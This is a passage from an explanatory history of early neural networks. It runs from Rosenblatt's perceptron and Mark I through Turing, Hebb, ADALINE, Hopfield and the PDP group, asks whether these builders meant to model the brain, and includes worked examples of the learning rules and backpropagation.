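| 2 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of 0, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the unit now gets all four right. The rule overshoots when it corrects the first mistake. It raises the bias along with the second weight, and the higher bias makes the unit fire when nothing is on, so a later correction has to lower the bias again.

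In Rosenblatt's version, the two inputs in the example would be association units, with a retina and a layer of random connections in front of them. His response unit had no bias, so the constant input would have to be an association unit that fires for every stimulus. He also didn't normally count a blank retina as a stimulus. Without the 00 case, OR is trivial because the answer is always yes.

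He also treated a total of exactly zero as wrong, whichever answer the trainer wanted. With that change, the same sequence takes nine corrections and ends with both weights at 2 and the bias at −1.

Rosenblatt and several colleagues refined a proof that this kind of training must succeed. They defined a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount at every correction but can't fall below a fixed limit, so the corrections must eventually stop. The stimuli may appear in any order, provided each one keeps recurring, and the connections may start with any values. The proof also gives a maximum number of corrections, but Rosenblatt admitted that it was usually a poor estimate. For OR with his treatment of zero, the formula gives a maximum of 44 corrections, while the rule needs nine.

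The theorem applies only if some setting of the connections solves the problem. Rosenblatt proved that one can build a perceptron that has a solution for every classification by giving it one association unit for each possible picture. But a retina of 400 on-or-off points has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures, a number with 121 digits, and he called such perceptrons generally "not very interesting as brain models". For any perceptron with fewer association units than stimuli, there is some classification that it can't learn. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book made limits of this sort famous.

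### The Mark I and the headlines

The laboratory supported the work for over a year as Project PARA, for "Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton", before the Office of Naval Research began to pay for it in July 1957. On 13 July 1958 *The New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. The preface to Rosenblatt's book quotes a more sensational headline from Oklahoma, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

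Like the newspapers, Rosenblatt exaggerated. In that summer's magazine article, he announced that there would soon be a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He thought it might eventually translate speech, write abstracts of scientific papers, land aircraft, and travel through space and describe what it found. He also wrote that the work grew out of a search for the physical mechanisms of human experience, and that nobody should expect practical applications soon. Still, a reader of that article could reasonably have thought the perceptron was an invention rather than a brain model.

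Rosenblatt had also promised too much in the article, which presents a theorem that a perceptron whose values gradually decay will sort any environment into meaningful classes without a teacher. In his book, he reported that three-layer perceptrons left to reinforce their own responses fail to settle into useful classifications, except under unusual conditions.

No such machine existed when the headlines appeared. Rosenblatt's results came from mathematics and from simulations on an IBM 704 computer, and he expected a working model within a year. That model was the Mark I, which had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Small motors turned adjustable resistors to set the values of the connections, and operators plugged in the wiring on a large panel. By February 1960 it had an instruction book, Hay, Lynch and Smith's *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (1960),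 which the laboratory produced under its Navy contract.

Smithsonian magazine describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher teaches the machine to tell men from women, using slides of faces and two switches, one for "man" or "woman" and one for "right" or "wrong". The machine misclassified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman. The Mark I had eight response units, each resembling one trainable neuron in a modern network, and hundreds of association units feeding them, though the article repeats the common description of it as imitating a single neuron.

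Its recorded successes were modest. Operators taught it to identify eight large block letters at varying positions on the retina. It also learned the whole alphabet, using a different on-or-off pattern of five response units for each letter. But this worked only if each letter always appeared in the same place, and Rosenblatt considered it about the limit of the machine's capacity. When the operators tried to teach it two typefaces at once, it never did better than about 85%. On a task that hard, the machine was likely to stop giving the right answer if a letter was moved from where it had learned it.

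The Mark I, the most famous perceptron, was a side product of Rosenblatt's brain-modelling programme as he described it. He wrote that researchers could learn little from physical machines at that stage that they couldn't learn from mathematics and simulation, though he expected this to change as the models grew. The Navy may have seen the machine differently, and Rosenblatt mentioned early studies of using perceptrons to interpret photographs.

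### Sending the errors back

The proof of learning covers only the last set of connections. Rosenblatt expected better results if the connections from the retina could learn too, and his book has a chapter on what he called "back-propagating error correction".

Association units, like the hidden units of a modern network, have no targets of their own, so Rosenblatt needed a way to assign each of them an error. He required this error to depend only on information available at the unit, which includes its activity, the signals it receives, the values of its outgoing connections, and the errors of the units those connections lead to.

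He then proved that no fixed rule of this kind is guaranteed to work. His example has two sensory, two association and two response units, with every connection starting at the same value. Both association units then receive the same signals, so a fixed rule keeps them identical, but the task requires them to behave differently.

His way out was chance. When a response unit is wrong, the procedure goes through the association units that lead to it:

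- If a unit is firing and pushes the response the wrong way, the procedure tries to turn it off, with probability p₁.
- If a unit is silent and would have pushed the right way, the procedure tries to turn it on, with probability p₂.
- If a unit is silent and would have pushed the wrong way, or had no effect, the procedure still tries to turn it on, with a smaller probability p₃.

To turn a unit on or off, the procedure applies the ordinary error correction to the unit's input connections. The third case activates units when none are responding and keeps useful units from becoming permanently inactive, even though it seems counterproductive. Rosenblatt proved that the procedure will eventually find a solution if one exists, as long as the values of the connections to the response units stay within limits.

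In the simulations, networks had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The smallest had only 20 association units for 40 different bars, so with fixed random connections there would often be no solution. Networks in which each unit had 50 fixed connections from the retina did worse than networks with four. When the 50 connections could change, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, these networks did better than those with four. Setting the probabilities too high made learning worse, because the association units kept changing before the last layer could use them. Rosenblatt therefore corrected the last layer first, and sent the error back only if the mistake remained.

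Rosenblatt's procedure was an early attempt at the problem that modern backpropagation solves. Because his units were either on or off, he couldn't tell how much a slight change in a weight would help, so the procedure had to guess. Modern networks avoid the deadlock in his proof by starting from random weights. He still listed an efficient way to train these connections among the open problems at the end of the book.

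### How good a model was it?

Rosenblatt said that a brain model's "ultimate test" is to predict something about living creatures that nobody has yet observed. The perceptron didn't get that far. His experiments with bars, squares and letters compared perceptrons with one another, and he didn't compare their learning curves with those of any animal.

The perceptron did best on the problem Rosenblatt began with, since perceptrons with random connections resisted damage well, as Lashley's animals had. By 1962, however, Rosenblatt was reporting that damage to the sensory areas of the cortex causes specific and lasting losses, and that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had evoked particular memories by stimulating particular points. Lashley's conclusion now seemed to hold mainly for the areas in between. Other networks that spread each memory over many connections also often resist damage, so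 this resistance is weak evidence for the perceptron in particular.

It did much worse on perception. In 1958 Rosenblatt had predicted that a perceptron with 100 association units for each response, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right about 92% of the time on figures it had seen and 85% on new ones. He called the mathematics behind this prediction a proof that the machine could form perceptual generalisations. In the book he called this only a weak kind of generalisation, since it depends on the new figure lighting many of the same retinal points as the old ones. Simple perceptrons had essentially no ability for what he now called "pure generalization", where there is no such overlap. They also couldn't pick out one object from a crowded scene, and they showed little resemblance to people in finding figures against a background.

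Rosenblatt understood how far the perceptron's learning was from a person's. A three-layer perceptron could learn checkers only if a teacher showed it what to do in every possible position, whereas a person learns the rules. To learn to add a million digits, it would have to represent every possible sequence of that length, though a person needs to remember only the running total and the next digit.

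His method was to find such mismatches and change the model. Four-layer perceptrons, and perceptrons whose association units influence one another, could learn to treat two images as similar if one had often changed into the other during training, as happens when an object moves across the visual field. This was his most promising result as brain modelling, because the learning needs no teacher and relies on image sequences that real environments provide.

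Biology shaped some of the design choices too. In the 1958 version, learning strengthened all of an association unit's outgoing signals at once, and feedback from the response units had to select the relevant ones. In 1962 Rosenblatt called the necessary feedback physiologically implausible and had learning change individual connections instead. The new version was also more efficient, but an engineer would have had no reason to care about physiological plausibility.

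Rosenblatt recognised that two features of the learning rule fit the brain badly. One is that corrections can turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one, though he wrote in his review of the physiology that, as far as anyone knew, a synapse can't change in this way. In the 1958 paper, he had considered a more realistic version with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, but it learned less efficiently.

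The other is the teacher, which has to know the right answer. Rosenblatt compared it to a *deus ex machina*. He tried a less informed teacher, which noticed mistakes but made corrections in a random direction. All ten simulated networks learned to tell horizontal from vertical bars within 300 stimuli under the normal rule, but only two of the same ten managed it within 2,000 under the random rule. He was working on a more natural scheme, in which the perceptron makes small temporary changes and keeps them only if a measure of its "discomfort" falls.

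Rosenblatt's strongest claim for the perceptron was about method. He argued that psychologists' learning theories took their constants from behaviour and used them to predict more behaviour, so a theorist could always adjust the constants to fit. He quoted a remark attributed to the chemist George Kistiakowsky, "given seven parameters, I could fit an elephant". The perceptron had six parameters, including the number of association units, their average threshold and the number of connections to each, and a researcher could in principle measure all six without looking at behaviour. If the predicted learning curve was then wrong, either the theory or the measurements had to be wrong.

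This is the right standard, and few brain models of the time could have met it. But the quantities he had in mind are properties of perceptrons, and nobody had measured their equivalents in an animal. The theory also needed connections to change in value with experience, which he admitted had not been demonstrated in the brain. So the bridge he claimed between biophysics and psychology was complete for simulated networks but only a proposal for brains. In the book he said that the theory was clearly far from adequately explaining human experience, and that the biological basis of memory remained "paramount in importance".

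Rosenblatt meant the term "brain model" seriously. His group at Cornell continued to study what it called cognitive systems, and his *Collected Technical Papers* (1963) was published under a Navy contract and a National Science Foundation grant. He later published extensively on experiments in which researchers injected extracts from the brains of trained rats into untrained ones to see whether the learning would transfer. According to Wikipedia's *Frank Rosenblatt*, he was acting co-chair of Cornell's Section of Neurobiology and Behavior when he died in a boating accident in 1971. That career makes it unlikely that he adopted "brain model" only as a label after the bad press.

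## Did the other early builders of neural networks want to model the brain?

Rosenblatt called the perceptron a brain model, but he was only one of many people who designed networks of neuron-like units between 1948 and 1960, and their stated purposes varied a good deal. If most of the others weren't trying to model the brain, then "neural networks were originally brain models" describes only two or three famous papers.

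### Turing's unorganised machines

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing used the analogy with the human brain as his guiding principle in discussing how machines might come to behave intelligently. He suggested that a baby's cortex is an "unorganised machine", which starts out largely random and becomes useful through training. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, think he was probably the first to consider building computing machines from randomly connected, neuron-like units.

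His simplest design, the A-type, is a set of units synchronized by a central clock. Each unit takes its inputs from two randomly chosen units. It outputs 0 if both inputs were 1 a moment earlier, and 1 otherwise. This operation, called NAND, is enough to build every other logical operation.

Turing made such a network trainable by putting a switch on every connection, and he called the result a B-type. A trainer sets the switches from outside. A switch inverts the signal when it is on, changing 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, and sends a constant 1 when it is off, which makes the receiving unit ignore that connection. Turing claimed that with enough units, a B-type could do any job.

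Copeland and Proudfoot noticed that this is false for B-types as Turing defined them, and they give exclusive OR (one input or the other, but not both) as a counterexample. A unit with both switches on computes ordinary OR, because it applies NAND to two reversed signals. With one switch on, it copies that signal, and with both off, it always outputs 0. In a network of such units, turning an input on can never turn the output off, but exclusive OR must turn off when the second input turns on. Putting two switches in a row on each connection fixes this, because the two reversals cancel out.

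Turing also had no procedure for finding the right settings. He experimented on paper with another machine, the P-type, which isn't a neural network. It makes some of its choices at random, and these stay tentative until a "pleasure" signal makes them all permanent or a "pain" signal cancels them all. He trained one with an added memory tape until it worked as a universal computer, but the method disappointed him because it was so unlike teaching a child.

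Turing seems to have wanted both a model of the brain and an intelligent machine. He described A-types as "about the simplest model of a nervous system" with randomly arranged neurons. While designing a computer for the laboratory, he wrote to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that he was more interested in "producing models of the action of the brain" than in practical computing. In his 1948 report, he also anticipated programs that prove theorems and the idea that intellectual work is mostly search, both of which became central to symbolic AI. His work is evidence against the view that brain modelling and AI were separate projects from the start.

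But he had little influence on the other builders. The report didn't appear in print until 1968, and Rosenblatt seems never to have heard of these networks. According to *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011), only a few researchers have continued the work.

### Hebb's theory and the IBM simulations

Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, wanted to "bridge the gap between neurophysiology and psychology". He most wanted to explain thought. Even a rat doesn't simply react to what is in front of it, so something must happen in its brain before it responds. Some theories at the time treated the cortex as a telephone exchange that connects senses to muscles, while others treated it as a uniform medium in which only the overall pattern of excitation matters. Hebb thought neither kind accounted for the delay between stimulus and response.

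He assumed that if cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, some growth or chemical change makes A better at firing B. He stated this in words, but textbooks now usually write it as a formula:

change in weight = η × (activity of A) × (activity of B)

Here η is a small number that sets the learning speed. Unlike Rosenblatt's error correction, this rule needs no teacher, because each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends. Hebb said the general idea was old. He thought the most likely mechanism was the growth of small contact points between cells, but admitted there was no direct evidence for it.

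Hebb's new idea, built on the rule, was that cells that are often active together gradually bind into a *cell assembly*, a group that can stay active for a short time after the stimulus has gone. He considered an assembly the simplest form of an image or idea, and explained a train of thought as a chain of assemblies. The circulating activity could also preserve a memory until the slower growth made it permanent.

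Hebb saw great potential in the mathematical networks of Rashevsky, McCulloch and Pitts, but thought that so far they had simplified the psychological problem "almost out of existence".

Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the logic of IBM's 701 computer, tested the theory by simulation. *AI Turns Fifty* (Cordeschi, 2007) reports that the first attempt failed because neurons that were active together didn't form assemblies. Rochester's team then tried a revised theory by Peter Milner, one of Hebb's students, on a network of 63 simulated neurons, each connected to about eight others.

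Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, compares Hebb's original network with a nuclear reactor to explain why it couldn't work. Activity stays level only if each firing neuron makes, on average, one other neuron fire. But a neuron is easier to fire when many others are already sending it signals, so the average rises with activity. A small increase in activity therefore grows until every neuron is firing as fast as it can, and a small decrease grows until the network is silent. These are the network's only stable states, "full on" and "full off", but a cell assembly needs something in between.

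Milner's solution was inhibition. In his model, a firing cell excites distant cells and also nearby short-fibred cells that suppress its neighbours. If one cell could fire ten others without inhibition, activity would grow from one cell to ten to a hundred, and the zones of inhibition would spread with it until only one impulse in ten fired a cell. Activity would then level off, because any further rise would crowd the inhibited zones together and let fewer impulses succeed, while a fall would let more succeed. Milner also assumed that the inhibitory cells have little effect on the cell that excited them, which lets a group of cells keep re-exciting itself.

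He had physiological grounds for some of this. Many physiologists doubted that neural inhibition existed when Hebb was writing, but by 1957 they generally accepted it. He chose other parts to get the behaviour he wanted, and admitted that he could only assume the quantities fell in the necessary range.

Rochester and his colleagues John Holland, Lois Haibt and William Duda reported the later results in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* (1956). Assemblies now formed, grew and split in a network that began unorganised. The team also found a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. But the assemblies still didn't behave quite as the theory required.

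Rochester said that a successful simulation would support Hebb's theory without proving that it correctly describes living nerves, while a failure might force a change in the theory. The simulations tested whether Hebb's assumption about single cells leads to what he said about assemblies, and on its own it didn't. Hebb had missed this flaw in his reasoning when he worked in words alone. So a computer company's early work on neural networks contributed to brain theory. In 1955 Rochester also co-signed the proposal for the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name.

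### Minsky, Farley and Clark, and the British builders

Marvin Minsky, later the perceptron's best-known critic, built a machine with about 40 artificial neurons at Harvard in 1951 with Dean Edmonds. *Before the Perceptron*, a short online history, calls it the first physical artificial neural network and describes its learning as Hebbian. When the operator pressed a button to reward it, the machine strengthened the connections that had recently carried a signal, so its learning depended on the operator's judgement as well as Hebb's idea.

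Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis at Princeton was called *Theory of Neural-Analog Reinforcement Systems and Its Application to the Brain-Model Problem*. The title leaves little doubt that he meant such networks to model the brain. But at a symposium in 1955 he told McCulloch that he was sceptical of one kind of model, in which memory is spread across the whole network. Rosenblatt would soon try to explain this kind of memory.

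In 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark at MIT ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network. Their units had thresholds and adjustable weights, and the training procedure resembled those that Rosenblatt later studied. Rosenblatt acknowledged that their network generalised from one pattern to another by a mechanism "essentially identical" to the one in simple perceptrons.

It's harder to say what Farley and Clark wanted. The titles of their papers refer to "self-organising systems", a term that covers both brains and machines. Pitts said in 1955 that they were "imitating the nervous system", while Newell was imitating the mind. In 1961 Herbert Simon grouped their work with Rochester's and Rosenblatt's and said that neural simulations, like his own programs, were meant to explain behaviour. These descriptions come from colleagues with their own views, so they are weaker evidence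 than a statement by Farley and Clark would be.

A group in Britain did similar work, and its members mostly named the nervous system in their titles. In 1954, Albert Uttley wrote memoranda on conditioned reflexes and on how the nervous system classifies signals. In 1956, W. K. Taylor published a paper on the electrical simulation of nervous functions. Uttley also trained a machine with nine light-sensitive cells to recognise T-shaped shadows. When Rosenblatt said in London in 1958 that only one earlier machine had improved spontaneously, an audience member replied that Rosenblatt must have assumed everyone there already knew about Uttley's work.

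### Copying the brain without understanding it

McCulloch, Rochester, Minsky and Pitts all took part in the 1955 symposium where Minsky questioned distributed memory. History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* (2014), named after the event, quotes McCulloch's opening remark that nature "has given us the working model". The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger distinguished there between simulating brain functions to build efficient machines that help with intellectual work and simulating them to understand the brain, which most of the early builders hadn't done. He argued that someone who only wants an efficient machine needn't follow nature, since aeroplanes don't fly as birds do, even though birds may have inspired people to fly.

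The British mathematician I. J. Good belonged to the group that wanted useful machines, but he thought nature might still be worth following. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) described two ways to design an intelligent machine. One is to analyse what intelligent activity involves and then program it, and the other is to imitate the physiology of the brain. Good pointed out that a builder might imitate intelligence without knowing what it is, by reproducing the brain's structure without understanding how it works.

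Hebb and Rosenblatt wanted the neural network to explain the brain, whereas Good wanted to use the brain as a design for the network. If the copy worked, the builder would have an intelligent machine without having to explain the brain, and might know no more than before about how intelligence arises.

The difficulty is deciding what to copy. Good listed fifteen features that might matter, including the vast number of neurons, all-or-none firing, inhibition, local randomness in the wiring, and the layers of the cortex. He also listed pleasure and pain, the effects of drugs, and mental illness. Without some understanding of the brain, a builder can't tell which of these are essential, and nobody in 1959 could have copied them all.

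Good favoured random wiring mostly for engineering reasons. A large enough random network will contain every circuit the machine could need, whereas a planned one may leave some out. He expected efficient machines to eventually combine a general-purpose computer, for the kinds of thinking people can analyse, with partly random networks for the rest. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range of about 13 to 30.

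He also introduced Rosenblatt as one of many people who believed that researchers interested in artificial intelligence could learn from the physiology of the brain. In his 1961 preface, Rosenblatt complained about readers who saw his programme as a contribution to AI. This introduction, made within a year of the first announcement, was a friendly example of that view.

### ADALINE

The electrical engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff were even further from biology. Their 1960 Stanford paper, *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, describes ADALINE, a single trainable unit whose inputs and output are each +1 or −1. They called the unit a neuron because it resembled a neuron model of von Neumann's, but they made little further use of biology. The name ADALINE came to stand for "adaptive linear neuron" and later, when neurons were out of fashion, for "adaptive linear element".

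They trained it with this rule:

Δwᵢ = η (d − s) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is an input, Δwᵢ is the change in its weight, d is the desired output, η is the step size, and s is the weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias, *before* the threshold turns it into +1 or −1.

The perceptron rule uses only the final output and changes nothing if that output is right. Suppose the inputs are +1 and −1, the sum is 0.4, and the desired output is +1. The threshold turns 0.4 into +1, so the perceptron rule makes no change. Widrow and Hoff's rule uses the difference between the desired output and the sum, which is 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, it raises the first weight and the bias by 0.06 and lowers the second weight by 0.06, which moves the sum to 0.58. If the sum had been 1.8, the rule would have lowered it towards 1, even though the output was already right by a wide margin.

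With small steps, Widrow and Hoff's rule moves the weights towards the values that give the smallest average squared error. This is useful when no setting gets every example right, because the rule settles near a good compromise while the perceptron rule keeps changing the weights forever. But the weights with the smallest squared error sometimes misclassify an example that another setting would get right, so the rule lacks the perceptron's guarantee of finding a perfect solution when one exists.

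Widrow and Hoff demonstrated ADALINE with a small machine that learned to classify patterns the operator entered on a four-by-four grid of switches. Its learning rule proved most useful in signal processing, where engineers have used it in filters that adjust themselves to cancel echoes and noise, for instance on telephone lines. These echo cancellers do much the same arithmetic as a perceptron, but engineers don't present them as a theory of memory.

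### A separate community, and older ancestors

Many people who worked on such devices didn't think of themselves as students of the brain or as AI researchers. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek argues that many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s identified with pattern recognition or machine learning, and that pattern recognition was a largely separate community, not a branch of AI. *Between the Booms*, an article in Communications of the ACM that reports his argument, adds that much of the work took place in engineering schools. A researcher who wants a machine to classify letters has no reason to care whether it resembles a brain, unless the resemblance makes it classify them better.

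The boundaries weren't sharp, though. Pitts described Oliver Selfridge, who did early simulations of pattern recognition, as one of those imitating the nervous system, and Selfridge also attended the Dartmouth workshop.

This community matters because, as Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog point out in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, machine learning researchers define their discipline partly by deciding which people and ideas from the past belong to it. These researchers now keep strong ties to AI and looser ones to pattern recognition.

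Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that neural networks go back to the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805 and Carl Friedrich Gauss said he had been using since the 1790s. Given a set of examples, the method finds the weights that make the sum of (d − s)² as small as possible, where s is a weighted sum of the inputs and d is the value it should match. A single layer of linear units trained to reduce squared error has the same formula and the same best weights. On this view, people had simple neural networks about 150 years before Rosenblatt, and the language of neurons was added later to a statistical method.

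The mathematics is correct, and it fits ADALINE very well, since Widrow and Hoff's rule approaches the least-squares solution one example at a time. It fits the others badly:

- McCulloch and Pitts didn't fit anything to data.
- Turing's networks had switches where later ones have weights.
- Hebb's rule has no desired output, so there is no error to square.
- Rosenblatt's rule stops as soon as the answers are right, whatever the squared error.

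Least squares also covers only networks without the nonlinear function that makes extra layers worth having.

Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog list the disputes over Schmidhuber's historical work among the field's recent controversies, and they warn that histories by practitioners tend to give too much space to whatever the writer was involved in. That is a reason to check such claims, and this one is correct as a statement about formulas.

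Tracing neural networks back to least squares doesn't show that the brain story is secondary, because people can use the same mathematics for different purposes. Gauss used least squares to work out where astronomers should look for the lost dwarf planet Ceres, and a psychologist can use the same calculation to model how an animal learns. The least-squares history is useful for understanding where a technique came from or what a trained network is doing mathematically, but to find out what Hebb or Minsky was trying to do, one has to read their work.

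Until about 1956, nearly all the early builders said they were modelling the nervous system, or their colleagues said so for them, though Turing also wanted intelligent machines. By 1960, some advocates of neural networks wanted a working device and took from the brain only what might help. The claim that neural networks began as brain models is therefore right about the first decade or so, but not everyone who built one before the 1980s was trying to explain the brain.

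| Builder | Year | Stated purpose | Relation to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1948 | Explore how machines could become intelligent, and model the brain | Random networks as a simple model of the infant cortex |
| Hebb | 1949 | Connect neurophysiology with psychology | A theory of the brain, with no machine |
| Minsky | 1951–54 | Apply trainable networks to the "brain-model problem" | Brain model |
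| Farley and Clark | 1954 | Simulate self-organising systems | Neuron-like units, which colleagues took as imitating nerves |
| Rochester and colleagues | 1956 | Test Hebb's theory on a computer | Brain model |
| Good | 1959 | Find a route to a useful artificial brain | A design to copy, with or without understanding |
| Widrow and Hoff | 1960 | Build circuits that adapt | A loose resemblance and a name |

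## Did the revival of the 1980s still aim to explain the brain?

Interest in neural networks faded in the 1970s, and people with different aims revived it in the 1980s. A physicist wondered whether large groups of neurons can compute for the same sort of reason that large groups of atoms can form a magnet. A group led by psychologists wanted a new theory of human thinking. Engineers at Bell Labs wanted a machine that could read handwritten digits, and according to Communications of the ACM, they began in the mid-1980s with ZIP code data from the US Postal Service. The engineers weren't offering a theory of the brain, but it's harder to say what the others were offering.

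### Memory as a physical process

The physicist was John Hopfield, who worked at Caltech and Bell Labs. In a magnet, each atom influences others, and together they settle into a stable arrangement. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether memory might arise in a similar way from many simple neurons, without a circuit that had evolved specifically for it.

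Hopfield's units are on or off, like those of McCulloch and Pitts, but every unit can influence every other, and the weight between two units is the same in both directions. To store a pattern, he set a weight of +1 between any two units that are in the same state in the pattern, and −1 between any two that differ. To store several patterns, he added up the weights that each would give. The rule is related to Hebb's, since units that are active together strengthen their connection. The network recalls a pattern by updating its units one at a time in random order. Each unit adds up the weights from all the units that are on, then turns on if the total is above zero and off if it is below.

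Suppose a network of five units stores the pattern 1 1 1 0 0, and someone starts it from 1 1 0 0 1, which has two mistakes:

| Update | State afterwards | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 1 0 0 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and turns on | 1 1 1 0 1 | 0 |
| Unit 5 receives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and turns off | 1 1 1 0 0 | −3 |

No further update changes anything, so the network has recovered the whole memory from a damaged part of it. The energy in the last column is minus the sum of the weights between all pairs of active units. Hopfield showed that an update never raises the energy if the weights are symmetric. The network therefore settles at a low point of energy, and the stored memories are low points. Physicists use a formula of the same form for a simple model of a magnet.

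In simulations with 100 units, the network almost always recalled five random patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half were recalled with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into very different patterns. Hopfield put the storage limit at roughly 0.15 patterns per unit.

Hopfield paid some attention to the biology. Earlier work on perceptrons had needed all the units to update in step, and he objected that there was no evidence of such a clock in the brain, so his units update at random moments. Real neurons needn't connect in both directions, so he tried removing one of each pair of connections. Recall got worse, but the memories remained stable. He also argued that the details of neurons might not matter much, just as sound waves depend on collisions between atoms but almost any reasonable force between the atoms will produce them.

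That argument resembles Rosenblatt's answer to Sutherland about gases, and it shares a weakness with McCulloch and Pitts's work, since findings about real neurons can't do much to confirm it. Hopfield didn't compare his results with recordings from any animal. He also proposed building the network as a chip that would keep working when some of its parts failed. His first sentence mentions both biological organisms and the construction of computers, and he seems to have taken both equally seriously. Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that enables "machine learning with artificial neural networks." The citation, in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), doesn't mention brains.

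### Parallel distributed processing

The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP) with colleagues in 1986. The title refers to networks in which many units work at once and each piece of knowledge is spread over many weights. The group studied how people recognise words, remember things and learn language. Rumelhart and McClelland wrote that they wanted to replace the "computer metaphor" for the mind with a "brain metaphor".

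They made only modest claims about neurons, though. In the opening chapter, written with Hinton, they said that physiological plausibility added to the appeal of their models but wasn't the main reason for it. "We are, after all, cognitive scientists," they explained. The volumes do include a chapter on the anatomy and physiology of the cortex, by Francis Crick and Chiko Asanuma.

The most important fact about neurons for their case was that they are slow. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognise a word in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence, far fewer than the AI programs of the day needed, so the brain must do a great deal in parallel. This physiological constraint is loose, since it doesn't favour any particular network.

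Their most debated model learned the past tenses of English verbs. It took the sound of a verb such as "go", coded as many small phonetic features, and produced the sound of its past tense. It had no hidden units and learned by a version of Rosenblatt's rule. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network then began to make mistakes like "comed" on verbs it had previously got right, and later recovered. Children go through a similar stage.

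Rosenblatt had called for this kind of comparison with a living learner but never made one. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the sudden change in the training set had caused the model's mistakes, and that children don't experience such a change. In any case, the model was judged only against children's behaviour. Recordings from neurons couldn't have supported or contradicted it, because nobody had said which neurons its units stood for.

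### A level above the neurons

Paul Smolensky, who belonged to the PDP group, thought that many people had misunderstood such models. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguished three levels at which one can describe a thinking person:

- At the *conceptual* level, the description uses the concepts people are aware of, such as the words "go" and "went". Symbolic AI programs work with these.
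- At the *subconceptual* level, it uses much finer features, such as a rounded vowel between two other kinds of sound. Smolensky placed connectionist networks here.
- At the *neural* level, it uses cells and synapses.

He compared typical networks with the cerebral cortex. Both have many continuously varying quantities and keep their knowledge in changeable connections. But neurons have positions in space and connect densely to their neighbours, while units have no location. Neurons send discrete pulses over long distances, use many kinds of signal and combine their inputs in intricate ways, whereas units send one kind of signal, a number, and add up their inputs. It was also unclear what a unit corresponds to, since its activity might represent one cell's voltage, one cell's firing rate or the average firing rate of a population.

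Smolensky concluded that "subsymbolic models should not be viewed as neural models." He thought it was a mistake to dismiss such a model just because nobody could see how to build it from neurons. He hoped the best ones would turn out to be good higher-level approximations of what neurons do, but he thought this was a very weak guide for choosing between models because so little was known.

Smolensky argued that modellers could not simply copy the brain because neuroscientists knew a lot about how it is arranged but little about how its activity changes over time during a mental task. He compared a modeller in this position to someone trying to model the solar system from detailed data on the coloured bands of the planets, without Newton's laws. He also noticed that as the networks became more powerful, researchers were designing them more for mathematical reasons and less for neural ones.

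John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, found the middle level plausible enough to explore. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a comment written before Smolensky's article appeared, he was even more interested in the idea that symbols might not be enough on their own, especially where intuition matters.

Smolensky's description fits most of the PDP work well, but it sets modellers an easier task than Rosenblatt did. Rosenblatt wanted a theory whose constants researchers could measure in the brain, and nobody knows where to measure the constants of a subconceptual model. His definition of a brain model was undemanding, so some PDP models might still qualify, though Smolensky would have called them models of the mind.

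### Backpropagation with two weights

The revival's most useful product was a method for training hidden units. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so he had to guess at the errors of the hidden ones. Those errors can be calculated exactly when units have a smooth or sloping response.

Take a chain with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = f(w₁x)  y = f(w₂h)

Here f is again the rectifier. Let x be 2, w₁ be 0.4 and w₂ be 0.5, and suppose the output should be 1.

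1. **Run the network forward.** The hidden unit gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the output is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The squared error is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.
2. **Find the effect of the output on the error.** For a small change in y, the error changes by 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2 times as much. The minus sign means that raising y reduces the error.
3. **Find the effect of the last weight.** Raising w₂ raises y by 0.8 times as much, so its effect on the error is −1.2 × 0.8 = −0.96.
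4. **Pass the effect back to the hidden unit.** Raising h raises y by 0.5 times as much, because w₂ is 0.5. The effect of h is therefore −1.2 × 0.5 = −0.6.
5. **Find the effect of the first weight.** Raising w₁ raises h by 2 times as much, so its effect is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2.
6. **Change both weights.** With a step size of 0.05, w₂ goes up by 0.048 to 0.548, and w₁ goes up by 0.06 to 0.46.

The output is now about 0.50 and the squared error about 0.25.

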